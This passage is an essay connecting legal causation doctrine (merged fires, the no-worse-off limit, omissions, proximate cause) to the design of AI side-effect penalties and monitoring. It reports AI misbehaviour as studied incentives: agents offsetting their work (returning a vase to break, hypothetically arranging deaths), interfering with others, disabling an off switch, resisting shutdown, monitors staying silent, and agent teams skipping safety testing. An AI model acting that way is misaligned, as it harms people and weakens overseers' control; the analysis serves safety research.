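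The judges made the driver keep paying. Lord Reid said the law compensates a man for what he can no longer do, rather than for the stiff leg itself, and that the man's present disability could have two causes. Lord Pearson was more worried about a gap in the compensation. Suppose the man earned £20 a week before the car hit him, £15 afterwards, and £12 after the shooting. The robber shot a man who was already lame, so he owes only the last £3. If the shooting also ended the driver's liability, nobody would owe the other £5, and the victim would get less money because a second person had injured him.

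In *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981), a man hurt his back at work in 1973 and could afterwards do only sedentary jobs. In 1976 he developed an unrelated spinal disease, which left him unable to work at all by the end of the year. This time, the House of Lords held that the employer did not have to pay for earnings lost after the disease would have ended his working life anyway.

Wright thinks the only possible explanation for the difference is that the robber was a wrongdoer and the disease was not. The same distinction appears in the older cases about merging fires. In *Kingston*, Owen suggested that the railway might have had a defence if it had proved that the other fire was natural. The legal scholar Henry Edgerton wrote in 1924 that we feel that justice requires liability when the harm would not have happened without human wrongdoing, but not when an innocent person or a natural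 force would have caused it.

Lord Wilberforce, one of the judges in *Jobling*, concluded that no universally fair rule exists and that the reasoning in *Baker* should not extend to other cases. He pointed out that a court often can't decide whether the second event was somebody's fault, since the person responsible may not be there to answer. Insurance and state benefits also affect whether a victim receives too much money or too little. According to LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, updated in March 2026, *Jobling* is still good law and *Baker* applies only to its own kind of facts.

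### Leaving the victim no worse off

Wright turns the distinction into a general rule, the no-worse-off limit. People who wrongfully cause a harm aren't liable for it if the same harm would almost certainly have happened even if no one had acted wrongfully. A defendant therefore can't reduce what they owe by showing that someone else's wrongdoing would have caused the same harm.

The comparison removes more than the but-for test does. To decide whether Ann must pay for the farmhouse, we remove both her careless fire and Ben's. If the house would still be standing without them, she pays for it. If lightning, not Ben, had started the southern fire, that fire would stay in the imagined world, and Ann would owe little or nothing.

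Wright adds that a defendant has to prove the harm would have happened anyway, and a mere probability is not enough. The loss that would have happened also has to be the same as the one that did. Suppose a carelessly built dam bursts, and the flood destroys a house that a lightning fire was about to reach. If the homeowner had no insurance, the flood left him no worse off. If he was insured against fire but not flood, the flood deprived him of an insurance payment, so the dam's owner has to pay.

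An English court reached a similar result in 1506. A man moved a parson's corn from a field, where stray cattle might have eaten it, to the parson's barn, where it perished anyway. The court made him pay even though he meant well. If the cattle had eaten the corn, their owner would have owed the parson its value, but apparently nobody was to blame for its loss in the barn.

The limit also applies when nobody could successfully sue the other wrongdoer. In a case against the cigarette maker Liggett, a federal law blocked claims about its failure to warn smokers after 1965. Its earlier and later conduct might each have been enough to cause a smoker's cancer. The judges thought it unfair to let Liggett use its legally protected later conduct to excuse its earlier conduct. Wright agrees, because immunity from a lawsuit does not make conduct innocent. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could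 not excuse its own wrongdoing by pointing to a reckless rival in a country that no court can reach.

### Should a natural fire excuse anyone?

The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts argues against the limit in notes that Wright quotes. It says that a wrongdoer whose conduct was enough on its own to cause the harm should not escape liability just because an innocent cause was also present. It acknowledges that the argument for liability is weaker here than when both causes are wrongful.

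Opponents also say that court decisions support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defendants are almost always liable when the other sufficient cause was a natural event, such as an avalanche. Wright checked the seven cases that the Restatement cites for its view and found that only one clearly supported it, in a remark that did not affect the outcome. The torts scholar David Fischer once claimed that most modern decisions ignore whether the other cause was innocent, but he later changed his mind and came to support the limit.

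Wright's reading of *Kingston* is open to question too. Owen begins the passage Wright quotes with "Granting that", so he may only have been assuming for the sake of argument that a natural fire would be a defence. He did not have to decide the point, because the fire's origin was unknown.

Wright defended the limit again in *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (2022), which criticizes a draft Restatement on remedies for rejecting it.

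*Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires* (Dillof 2014) gives a harder example. A careless taxi driver permanently disables a healthy teacher on the way to a cruise ship. The ship sails without the teacher and hits an iceberg, and everyone on board drowns. Dillof would reduce the teacher's compensation because the teacher would otherwise have drowned, but he calls this a minority view. He contrasts this with a teacher whose incurable cancer would have forced him to retire in six months anyway. In that case, it is well established that the driver owes only six months of lost wages.

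Dillof would reduce damages only if the victim would have suffered the identical harm anyway. Wright discusses a similar case in which a broken leg keeps someone off a plane that crashes. He would make the defendant pay for the leg because the crash would not have caused that injury. The two views may be compatible, since a broken leg and years of lost wages are different losses. Under either view, the defendant can't claim to have saved the victim's life and subtract its value from the damages.

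### Which substitutes could excuse the pump system?

An impact penalty could use the no-worse-off limit to decide what stays in the baseline. Suppose the pump system has no permission to drain the pond. The table shows its penalty for draining all 100 units if various other things would have drained them anyway.

| What would have emptied the pond without the system | Penalty with an absence baseline | Penalty with the no-worse-off limit |
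|---|---:|---:|
| A drought, almost certainly | 0 | 0 |
| A drought, with a 92% chance | 8 | 100 |
| A contractor with a permit, almost certainly | 0 | 0 |
| A rival's system without a permit, almost certainly | 0 | 100 |
| The same system, after a second attempt to start it | 0 | 100 |

The last row makes Armstrong's relay mostly unnecessary. If it is wrong for the system to drain the pond today, it would be just as wrong for the system to drain it tomorrow, after a second attempt to start the system. The system therefore can't use what it would do tomorrow as an excuse for draining the pond today.

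The limit also helps with groups. The comparison removes everyone's wrongful draining at once, so when two systems back each other up, the backup no longer excuses either one. The same is true of the five machines at the sluice gate, even when three were enough to open it. Without the wrongful pushes, the gate stays closed and the pond stays full.

However, the limit only reduces a liability that already exists, so another test must first identify which machines contributed. If a sixth machine stood beside the gate and never pushed, removing everyone's wrongful conduct would still save 100 units of water, but that machine should not get a penalty.

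The results also depend on the permit. If no law or agreement covers the pond, nobody can say whether the rival's system would be acting wrongfully, so the last two rows of the table can't be filled in. Lord Wilberforce's difficulty also applies, because the AI would have to judge things that rivals, contractors and operators never did and so can't explain.

The near-certainty rule is probably the easiest part to adopt. With an ordinary absence baseline, a 92% chance of drought is enough to make draining the pond worthwhile. The rule reduces the penalty for draining it only when the drought is almost certain. This still depends on accurate forecasts. If the system is sure that 100 ponds are about to dry up and drains them all, but 20 would have survived, it has destroyed 20 ponds without a penalty. In court, the victim's lawyers would have challenged each forecast, but an AI that checks its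 own forecasts has no such opponent.

Wright thinks tort law exists mainly to put right an injustice between two people, and secondarily to deter. On this view, there is nothing to put right if the victim would have suffered the same loss from an innocent cause. He notes that the limit would rarely apply in criminal law, where the wrong is to the public. Designers concerned mostly with public harm may therefore prefer to give no discount at all, even for a drought.

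Despite all this, an AI could still hold people to the baseline. If the contractor had a permit, he stays in the imagined world, and a penalty for changes in either direction still gives the system a reason to pump out his 60 units.

### "A source other than a foundation model"

Lawmakers have already had to decide which substitutes count when a developer assesses the dangers of its own AI. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of very large models to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, assess those risks whenever they release a new frontier model, and every three months send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of such models. These duties depend on how the bill defines "catastrophic risk."

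The definition leaves out risks from information a model gives users if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model, like those behind chatbots). A developer doesn't have to count the risk from its model repeating a dangerous chemical procedure if anyone can read it in a textbook, but does if the only other sources are rivals' chatbots, however many offer it.

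This prevents developers from all excusing themselves by pointing to one another. A California Legislature summary of the bill's amendments mentions only "a publicly available source", and a rival's public chatbot might have counted as one under that wording.

SB 53 sorts substitutes by type, whereas Wright sorts them by fault. Under SB 53, a rival's model can't serve as an excuse even if the rival released it lawfully and carefully, but a public website can, even if someone posted the information there illegally. Sorting by type is cruder but much easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether the rival was at fault.

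Excluding only foundation models from the possible substitutes leaves at least one awkward case. Suppose someone gets a dangerous procedure from a chatbot and posts it on a website. The website is not a foundation model, but the procedure came from one. If the website counts as a substitute source, one model's answer could excuse every later model that gives the same answer.

The exclusion covers only information. The California Assembly's analysis also lists other catastrophic risks, including a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could not exclude those risks by pointing to a textbook that explains how to do the same thing.

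OpenAI's rules take more account of rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Wright's rule, a rival's carelessness would not excuse weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but the least careful developer can still lower the level of protection that others have to exceed.

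Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists several factors for the model to weigh when deciding whether to help, including how much its help adds to what is freely available, how severe the harm would be, and how directly the model would contribute to it. An easily available substitute therefore makes a refusal less likely, but the model may still refuse because of the other factors.

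Both that guidance and SB 53 concern what people could find elsewhere, whereas the but-for test concerns what would have happened. A man might be able to find a poison recipe in a library but give up after an afternoon of looking. If a chatbot instead gives him the recipe in ten seconds and he uses it to poison someone, the chatbot is a but-for cause of the poisoning, even though the recipe was public.

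### If a substitute is three months away

A substitute may also arrive late. If a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, makes some harmful activity possible, not releasing it may only delay that activity until a downloadable model catches up. For example, the best downloadable model might be three months behind the closed one, and the best American downloadable model six months behind.

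Suppose people would use a closed model to do 100 units of damage, spread evenly over two years, and a downloadable model would let them do damage at the same rate starting three months later. Without the closed model, 12.5 units of damage would not happen within those two years, so a penalty based on its absence would be 12.5 instead of 100. With a six-month gap, the penalty would be 25. Which figure applies depends partly on whether a foreign company's model may count as a substitute.

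The gap may also depend on the leading model. Developers of downloadable models can copy a leader's methods and train on its answers, so without the leader they might need nine months instead of three. The penalty would then be 37.5. Any measured gap comes from a world that contains the leaders, but an absence baseline requires the gap in a world without one of them.

A delay can also prevent a harm completely. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software, and the engineers need two months to repair it. Attackers with immediate access to the closed model could break in during those two months, but if they had to wait three months for a downloadable model, the flaw would already be fixed.

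## When the absence begins, and failures to act

The AI's imagined absence also has to begin at some moment. Designers can imagine the AI absent from the start or only for its latest action. Instead of imagining its absence, they can also compare the present with the day the AI began work.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared these three baselines. After each action, their agent receives

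r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the distance between the two states. β sets the weight of the penalty, like μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. The three baselines differ only in s′.

| Baseline | Baseline state s′ at step t | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀, the world as it was when the AI began | Stop changes that other people would make |
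| Absence from the start | sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world at step t if the AI had done nothing since step 0 | Undo the good effects of its own task |
| Stepwise | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world at step t if the AI had done nothing in place of its latest action | Leave its own delayed harms in place |

In the second row, the AI is idle rather than never switched on, a difference that hardly matters in a simple simulation.

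The starting state is the easiest baseline to measure and probably the worst. Suppose a farmer takes 40 units of water from the pond every summer for cattle. By September, an idle pump system scores −40 because of the farmer's use, and it can get back to 0 by blocking the farmer's pipe. This is interference, in which an AI stops changes that others would have made because the penalty counts them against it. The other two baselines give the system no reason to block the pipe, because the farmer would have taken the water even if the system had done nothing.

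Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later turned this into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that the AI's score depends only on side effects. If any plan then scores better than the default, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. With a starting-state baseline, the pump system fails the test because blocking the pipe scores better than doing nothing.

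### The sushi and the vase

The 2018 experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent learned by keeping a table of how well each action worked in each situation. It trained for 10,000 rounds and made no random moves in the last 1,000. A score of 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 meant the bad behaviour the test was designed to detect. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the best, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight prevented the bad behaviour.

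They also tried several versions of d. The main one, relative reachability, is the average over all possible states x of

max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In one version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. In the other, R shrinks by 1% for every step needed to get there, so the agent gets a penalty for an action if it makes a state even slightly harder to reach.

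In the interference test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. With no penalty, it scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, it scored 0. Eaten sushi can't be brought back, so the agent avoided the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. The other two baselines gave nearly perfect scores.

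In the second test, a vase on the belt would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking it off. When the baseline was the agent's absence from the start, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, in which an AI undoes the effects of its own task to return the world to the baseline. It happened under five of the eight versions of the penalty and, some of the time, under a sixth. The other two versions counted only irreversible losses, so the agent received no penalty for taking the vase off and had no reason to put it back. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt under all eight versions.

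These results show that an agent that optimises the formula does have these incentives, but they provide little evidence about how often a modern system would behave this way. The agent also had a perfect simulator for working out what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has one for a hospital or a city.

### Restoring the death rate

Offsetting is more disturbing when the task is to save lives. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 150 for giving a cure to 100 patients who would otherwise die this year. It also gets a penalty of 1 for each death by which the year's total differs from the baseline.

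If the baseline is the AI's absence from the start, those 100 patients die in the baseline. If the AI gives the cure and stops there, it scores 150 − 100 = 50. If it gives the cure, collects its reward, and then arranges 100 deaths, the death toll matches the baseline and it scores 150. The victims need not be the patients it cured, because the designers' list records only the number of deaths.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. The AI receives a penalty of 100 when it gives the cure, and from then on the patients' survival is part of the baseline. Killing 100 people would add another penalty of 100, for a total of −50.

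Designers could also stop counting saved lives as an impact, which would leave nothing to offset in this example. But the vase experiment suggests that counting only losses isn't always enough. Relative reachability never penalises gains, yet the version that shrank with distance still led the agent to put the vase back. In a separate test with absence from the start as the baseline, some penalties that ignored gains also led the agent to disable an off switch, but penalties that also counted gains did not.

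Offsetting also gets worse with time. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions based on a change before the AI reverses it. By the end of the year the cured patients may have gone back to work or had children.

### The red light

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harms. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling when the next step begins. Doing nothing at that point would also lead to a broken vase, so the AI receives no penalty when the vase hits the ground.

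The usual fix is an inaction rollout. After each action, the AI predicts two futures, one following the action and one following a moment of inaction, and assumes in both that it does nothing afterwards. The vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the AI incurs a penalty as soon as it lets go.

This works for the vase, but it fails when the AI has to set something dangerous in motion and could still stop it. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 150 for reaching the end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to get there, and once it is moving, it keeps going unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing further along the road, where the car has a red light. Hitting the pedestrian counts as an impact of 100, and stopping at the light reduces the reward by 1 because of the delay.

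When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will run over the pedestrian if it does nothing more, so the AI immediately receives a penalty of 100, whether or not it later stops. At the light, running over the pedestrian has become the default and adds no further penalty, and braking is a departure from that default.

| What the car does at the light | Absence from the start | Stepwise, counting only losses | Stepwise, counting gains and losses |
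|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs over the pedestrian | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stops, then drives on | 149 | 49 | −51 |

With the stepwise baseline, the car therefore runs over the pedestrian to save 1 point in one version and 101 in the other. In the second version, sparing the pedestrian counts as a large impact because the pedestrian would have died had the car done nothing. A baseline of absence from the start compares the outcome with a parked car and an unharmed pedestrian, so the car stops.

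In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and then has no reason to close the door.

This is why Krakovna sees a trade-off. A stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, and the result then becomes part of the baseline, so the AI gains nothing by killing a patient it has cured or closing a door it has opened. A baseline in which the AI is absent from the start gives it a reason to do both. People wanted the patient cured for its own sake, whereas the open door was only a means of getting to the shop, but neither baseline includes that information.

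Krakovna prefers to define the AI as absent from the start and to rely on the task reward to keep the AI from undoing its work. The hospital would give the AI a reward of 150 only if the patients were still alive at the end of the year. Curing them and stopping would then score 50, while curing them and arranging deaths among them would score 0.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore the damage it does while keeping the task complete. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. And an AI that earns its reward for as long as the patients live has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

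Designers could compromise by restarting the absence each time the AI collects a reward. The cured patients would then become part of the new baseline, but the AI would still have to close doors on the way to the cure. However, a baseline that restarts also allows the self-built backup pump. Naiff and Goel consider another compromise, in which the AI compares a whole plan with doing nothing over a limited window. A robot would then close the door behind it without trying to reverse last year's work, but the penalty would miss any harm that arrived after the window ended.

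The stepwise baseline has stayed in use despite this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it doesn't penalise one action several times, and partly because it guarantees that doing nothing is never penalised. The cautious default action in Overman and Bayati's method is also stepwise, and can be either deferring or doing nothing.

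### No general duty to rescue

A guarantee that doing nothing carries no penalty closely resembles an old legal rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have happened if they had acted. For example, a stranger who watches a child drown and doesn't throw the rope at his feet passes the but-for test as a cause of the death, but in most cases he is not liable.

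Counting omissions as causes gives every event far too many causes. The Spanish Armada would presumably have won if Martian spaceships had helped it, so under a but-for test the Martians' failure to help is a cause of its defeat.

The law generally doesn't hold people liable for failing to act, but it makes three exceptions. People can be liable if they have a special status, such as being a child's parent, if they have undertaken the task, or if they created the danger. Even then, the harm usually has to depend on their failure to act. The stepwise baseline follows the general rule but leaves out the exceptions. Adding the exceptions for undertaking a task and creating a danger looks like a plausible repair.

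The first example concerns undertaking. A hospital dismisses its night nurses in December and switches on an AI in January to watch the patients' monitors. If nobody watched, 30 patients a year would die of problems that somebody could have caught, compared with 2 a year when the nurses were on duty. The penalty is again 1 for each death above or below the baseline. The table covers the case where the hospital could not quickly hire new nurses.

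| Baseline | Deaths in baseline | Penalty if the AI ignores the monitors (30 deaths) | Penalty if it watches them well (3 deaths) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stepwise | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| AI never came on in January | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Nurses still do the job | 2 | 28 | 1 |

Under both of the usual baselines, the AI is penalised for saving its patients but not for ignoring them. The nurses have gone by January, so if the AI's imagined absence begins then, nobody is watching the patients. Following the undertaking exception, the absence would begin in December, before the hospital gave up its other way of watching them.

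The same repair works for an example from Lindner and colleagues, in which an AI takes over from a human driver on the road. Even a baseline in which the AI is absent from the start is dangerous, because the car is already moving and nobody is driving it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the human kept driving, a crash caused by the AI's inaction counts in full.

It works less well over time. After a decade, nobody can say what the night nurses would have done with the drugs and equipment that arrived after they left. It also can't be applied to a job that people never did, such as checking every line of a hospital's software each night.

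Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related baseline in 2021 that avoids some of the guesswork. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes it as the expected performance of an AI that always hands the decision to a human. Using this baseline doesn't require knowing who used to do the job. It suits a hospital ward better than a car with half a second to brake, and it depends on someone who knows how to do the work still being there.

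### Dangers the AI created

The red-light case fits the third exception. A driver who sets a car moving has created a danger and can't defend running someone over by saying he did nothing at the light. Designers could keep the stepwise baseline in general but use an earlier baseline for any danger the AI itself had created. At the light, they would then compare the outcome with the car having stayed parked. The AI would be penalized 100 if it hit the pedestrian, and would no longer be penalized when it pulled away just because a collision was forecast. Hitting the pedestrian would score 50 and stopping 149.

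This also separates the two kinds of offsetting better than either baseline alone. The AI has to deal with an open door on a windy day because the door is a danger, but it has no reason to reverse a patient's cure, since a cured patient is not a danger.

But someone has to decide what counts as a danger, and the AI could leave in place a slow harm that nobody had recognised as a danger. Designers could reduce this risk by treating every large predicted change as a danger until a person approved it, though the AI would then have to ask about the cure as well.

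Neither exception requires an AI to rescue a stranger. If a child falls into the pond while the pump system is running, and the system played no part in the fall, the system can leave the alarm silent without penalty. The law treats a human bystander the same way. But a penalty that counts changes in both directions is worse than the law here, because it would penalize the system for saving the child. Designers who want the system to rescue the child would have to include that in the task reward.

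### A hired car with bad brakes

Even when it is clear who should have acted, two parties may both have failed to act. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Alabama, 1928), a rental company carelessly failed to find or repair a car's bad brakes. The driver who rented the car carelessly failed to press the brake pedal and hit a pedestrian.

Suppose a company fails to repair a car's brakes, the driver never presses the pedal, and a pedestrian is hurt. Neither failure is a but-for cause, because correcting only one of them would not have prevented the injury, although the pedestrian would have been unhurt if both the company and the driver had done their jobs.

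Courts hold each wrongdoer liable when fires merge. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is usually no liability for overdetermined omissions, where each failure to act would have been enough for the harm, even when every omission was somebody's fault. It also reports that there is never liability when one of the safeguards was missing for natural reasons.

Wright describes the decisions a little differently. In *Saunders* and many similar cases, the courts cleared whoever had failed to provide the safeguard but treated the failure to use it as a cause. For instance, a hotel had no fire escape, and a guest who died in a fire had never looked for one. The court held that the hotel's failure did not cause the death. On this reading, the rental company is not liable, but the careless driver may be.

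Wright explains the difference by the order of the steps in a safeguard. Braking begins when someone presses the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only after that. Since nobody pressed it, the bad brakes "never came into play". He contrasts this with a fire that can be prevented only if two people each turn off their own switch. Neither switch depends on the other, so if both people forget, both failures are causes.

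The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, doubts that the driver's failure comes first in any sense that matters. He writes the case as two equations:

brakes operate = brakes repaired AND pedal pressed

pedestrian hit = NOT brakes operate

Swapping "brakes repaired" and "pedal pressed" leaves the equations unchanged, so a definition of causation based only on this structure must treat both failures alike. Further facts could distinguish them. If the driver could also have steered around the pedestrian, his inaction would matter in a way that the company's did not. If he didn't press the pedal because he had just learned that the brakes were bad, the company's failure would have led to his.

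Fischer also reports that Wright reversed his position, and by 2022 was arguing that the rental company's failure has priority because the brakes were defective before the driver failed to press the pedal. Designers should be wary of building a causal ordering into a penalty when the leading defender of such an ordering has argued for both orders.

### Two monitors that stay silent

AI developers can easily recreate the brakes case. Suppose two AI monitors watch an agent that is about to delete a hospital's records, a loss of 100. To reduce false alarms, the company blocks an action only if both monitors flag it, and neither flags the deletion. If only one had flagged it, the deletion would still have gone through, so neither monitor's failure to flag it is a but-for cause of the loss.

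Under the usual baselines, each monitor would escape a penalty anyway, because a switched-off monitor is silent too. The undertaking repair correctly compares each monitor with one that does its job and objects. But under the two-objection rule, each monitor still has the defense that its own objection would have changed nothing.

If one objection is enough to block the deletion, each monitor's silence is a but-for cause of it, no matter how many monitors stay silent. Duplication has the opposite effect on pumps. If several pumps are running and each could drain the pond alone, none is a but-for cause, because the others would have drained it anyway.

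That is true in hindsight, once everyone has stayed silent. A monitor deciding beforehand has to guess what the others will do. Suppose any single objection is enough, objecting carries a penalty of 1, and the monitor gives each of the others an independent 50% chance of objecting. With one other monitor, the expected penalty for staying silent is 50, so it objects. With seven others, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, so the expected penalty for staying silent is about 0.8. That is less than the penalty for objecting, so the monitor stays silent. If all eight reason this way, nobody objects.

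### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Psychologists who study bystanders call something similar diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act if they were alone fail to act in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether it also happens in teams of AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. All the agents ran the same Claude model. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each assigned one part of the program.

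The agents received two goals that they couldn't both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which already brings the average to about $1,445. The experiment tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

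The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Capability doesn't explain the pattern in general, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

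To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for about 84% of it. This is a statistical association, and on the news task it held consistently for only one model. The study covered only Claude models.

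The coders' omissions were probably not overdetermined in the way the brakes were. All eight could run the program and edit the shared files, so in many runs any one of them could have found and fixed the fault. Each failure to do so may have been a but-for cause of the result. The coders behaved more like bystanders who follow the general legal rule and leave alone whatever isn't their job. This is hard to train away because staying within an assigned task is often good behaviour in an agent.

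The most effective remedy resembled the undertaking exception. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program and named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. Group chat closed part of the gap for some models, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

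Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also didn't close the gap. A sentence in a prompt is a much weaker incentive than a penalty in training, so the result doesn't prove that penalizing every agent for a shared omission would fail. But it suggests that a designer with eight monitors should also decide which one has to report a problem.

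## Remote, accidental and unprovable effects

In most of the cases so far, the but-for test misses an obvious cause of a harm, such as the fire that reached the farmhouse first. The test can also treat far too many events as causes, because every event depends on an enormous number of earlier ones.

In *Denny v. New York Central* (1859), a railroad carelessly left a load of Boston-bound wool at Syracuse for six days. When the wool reached Albany, workers put it safely in the company's depot, where a flood of the Hudson River then soaked it. The jury found that without the delay, the wool would have left for Boston before the flood, so the delay was a but-for cause of the damage.

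The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set the verdict aside anyway. It held that wrongdoers are responsible for the proximate consequences of their actions, not the remote ones. It relied on a Pennsylvania case in which a lame horse had slowed a canal boat. The boat met an extraordinary flood that it would have avoided with a healthy horse, but its owners did not have to pay for the lost cargo.

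The owner of the wool would probably have done better in New York, where the Court of Appeals held the same railroad liable in *Michaels v. New York Central Railroad* (1864). The railroad had left a box of cloth and velvet in an Albany freight house for at least three days in February 1857 before the river rose higher than it had in thirty years. The judges reasoned that the goods would not have been there but for the railroad's negligence. Besides the delay, they criticised its workers for doing almost nothing to move the box as the water rose.

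In *Condict v. Grand Trunk Railway Company*, the railway's only fault was delay. The goods waited six days at Sarnia and burned with the depot. The railway had to pay, and the New York judges acknowledged that *Denny* directly conflicted with New York law. In *Railroad Company v. Reeves* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Massachusetts and excused a carrier whose negligence was only a remote cause of a flood loss.

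### Did the delay make a flood more likely?

The results look less contradictory if we ask whether each delay raised the chance of the harm, although the judges didn't put it that way. The wool in *Denny* was delayed in Syracuse, away from the Hudson. It passed through Albany six days late, but before anyone knew about the flood, one week there was about as risky as another. The box in *Michaels* was delayed beside the river. If it would normally have been there for half a day, three extra days made it seven times as likely to be there during a flood. The goods at Sarnia were likewise delayed where the harm happened, in the depot that burned.

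Lawyers have several other ways to exclude accidental effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people aren't liable for harm that came about through a coincidence, meaning an extremely unusual combination of events, unless they used the coincidence to cause the harm. Many courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Critics call this test redundant because a court that reaches the question of causation has already found the person careless, which usually means they should have foreseen the harm.

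Under a narrower test, people are liable only for the kind of harm that made their act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, his death was not part of that risk. But courts don't apply this test consistently. If a man with an unusually thin skull dies from a blow, the person who hit him is liable for his death, even if nobody could have known about the skull. The law treats the thin skull, which existed before the blow, very differently from the flood in *Denny*, which came after the delay.

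An impact penalty based on probabilities already includes one of these filters. If the railroad in *Denny* had compared the chance of flooded wool with and without the delay, the two figures would have been almost equal, so the penalty for flooding would have been close to zero.

### Apricots on election day

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted this result for accidents. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice over Bob. That vote decides the election for Alice. The breakfast is a but-for cause of her victory, but they don't think it should count as a high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

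They therefore count only effects that someone could have predicted. If the AI thinks Alice has a 50% chance of winning whatever it serves, the breakfast has no measured impact on the result. If it knows the voter so well that it expects the apricots to raise Alice's chance to 95%, the difference is 0.45, and the same breakfast is a serious intervention. That seems right, since the AI would then be choosing the winner.

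The problem extends well beyond one election, because chaos means that almost any action eventually moves most of the air molecules in the atmosphere. Any exact arrangement of particles either includes a running AI or doesn't, so it can occur in at most one of the two worlds. If we compared the worlds at that level of detail, we would always conclude that the AI had changed everything.

Their coarser list of measurements deals with this by coarse-graining, which means sorting possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every measurement on the list has the same value in both. The quantity R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| is the largest gap between a cell's probability with the AI on (X) and with it off (¬X). Chaotic weather has little effect on R. The AI will change next year's air pressure in Dhaka, but it can't predict in which direction, so the probabilities are nearly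 the same with the AI on or off.

Armstrong and Levinstein would put millions or billions of variables on the list, including the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Their idea is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The variables don't need careful definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. But the method has to stop the AI early, because an AI that had already taken over the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked.

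The formula works poorly on such a long list. Suppose the list contains the level of our pond and ten independent weather readings, each equally likely to fall into any of ten ranges, so there are ten billion possible weather patterns. The chance of a full pond with one particular pattern is one in ten billion without the pump system, and zero if the system drains the pond. R is therefore one in ten billion, even though the system is certain to empty the pond.

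Designers can fix this fairly easily. If they compare one variable at a time, the difference for the pond's level is 1. They could also add up the differences for all the sets of values and halve the total, which again gives 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work. Either change keeps their basic idea.

### Victims nobody can name

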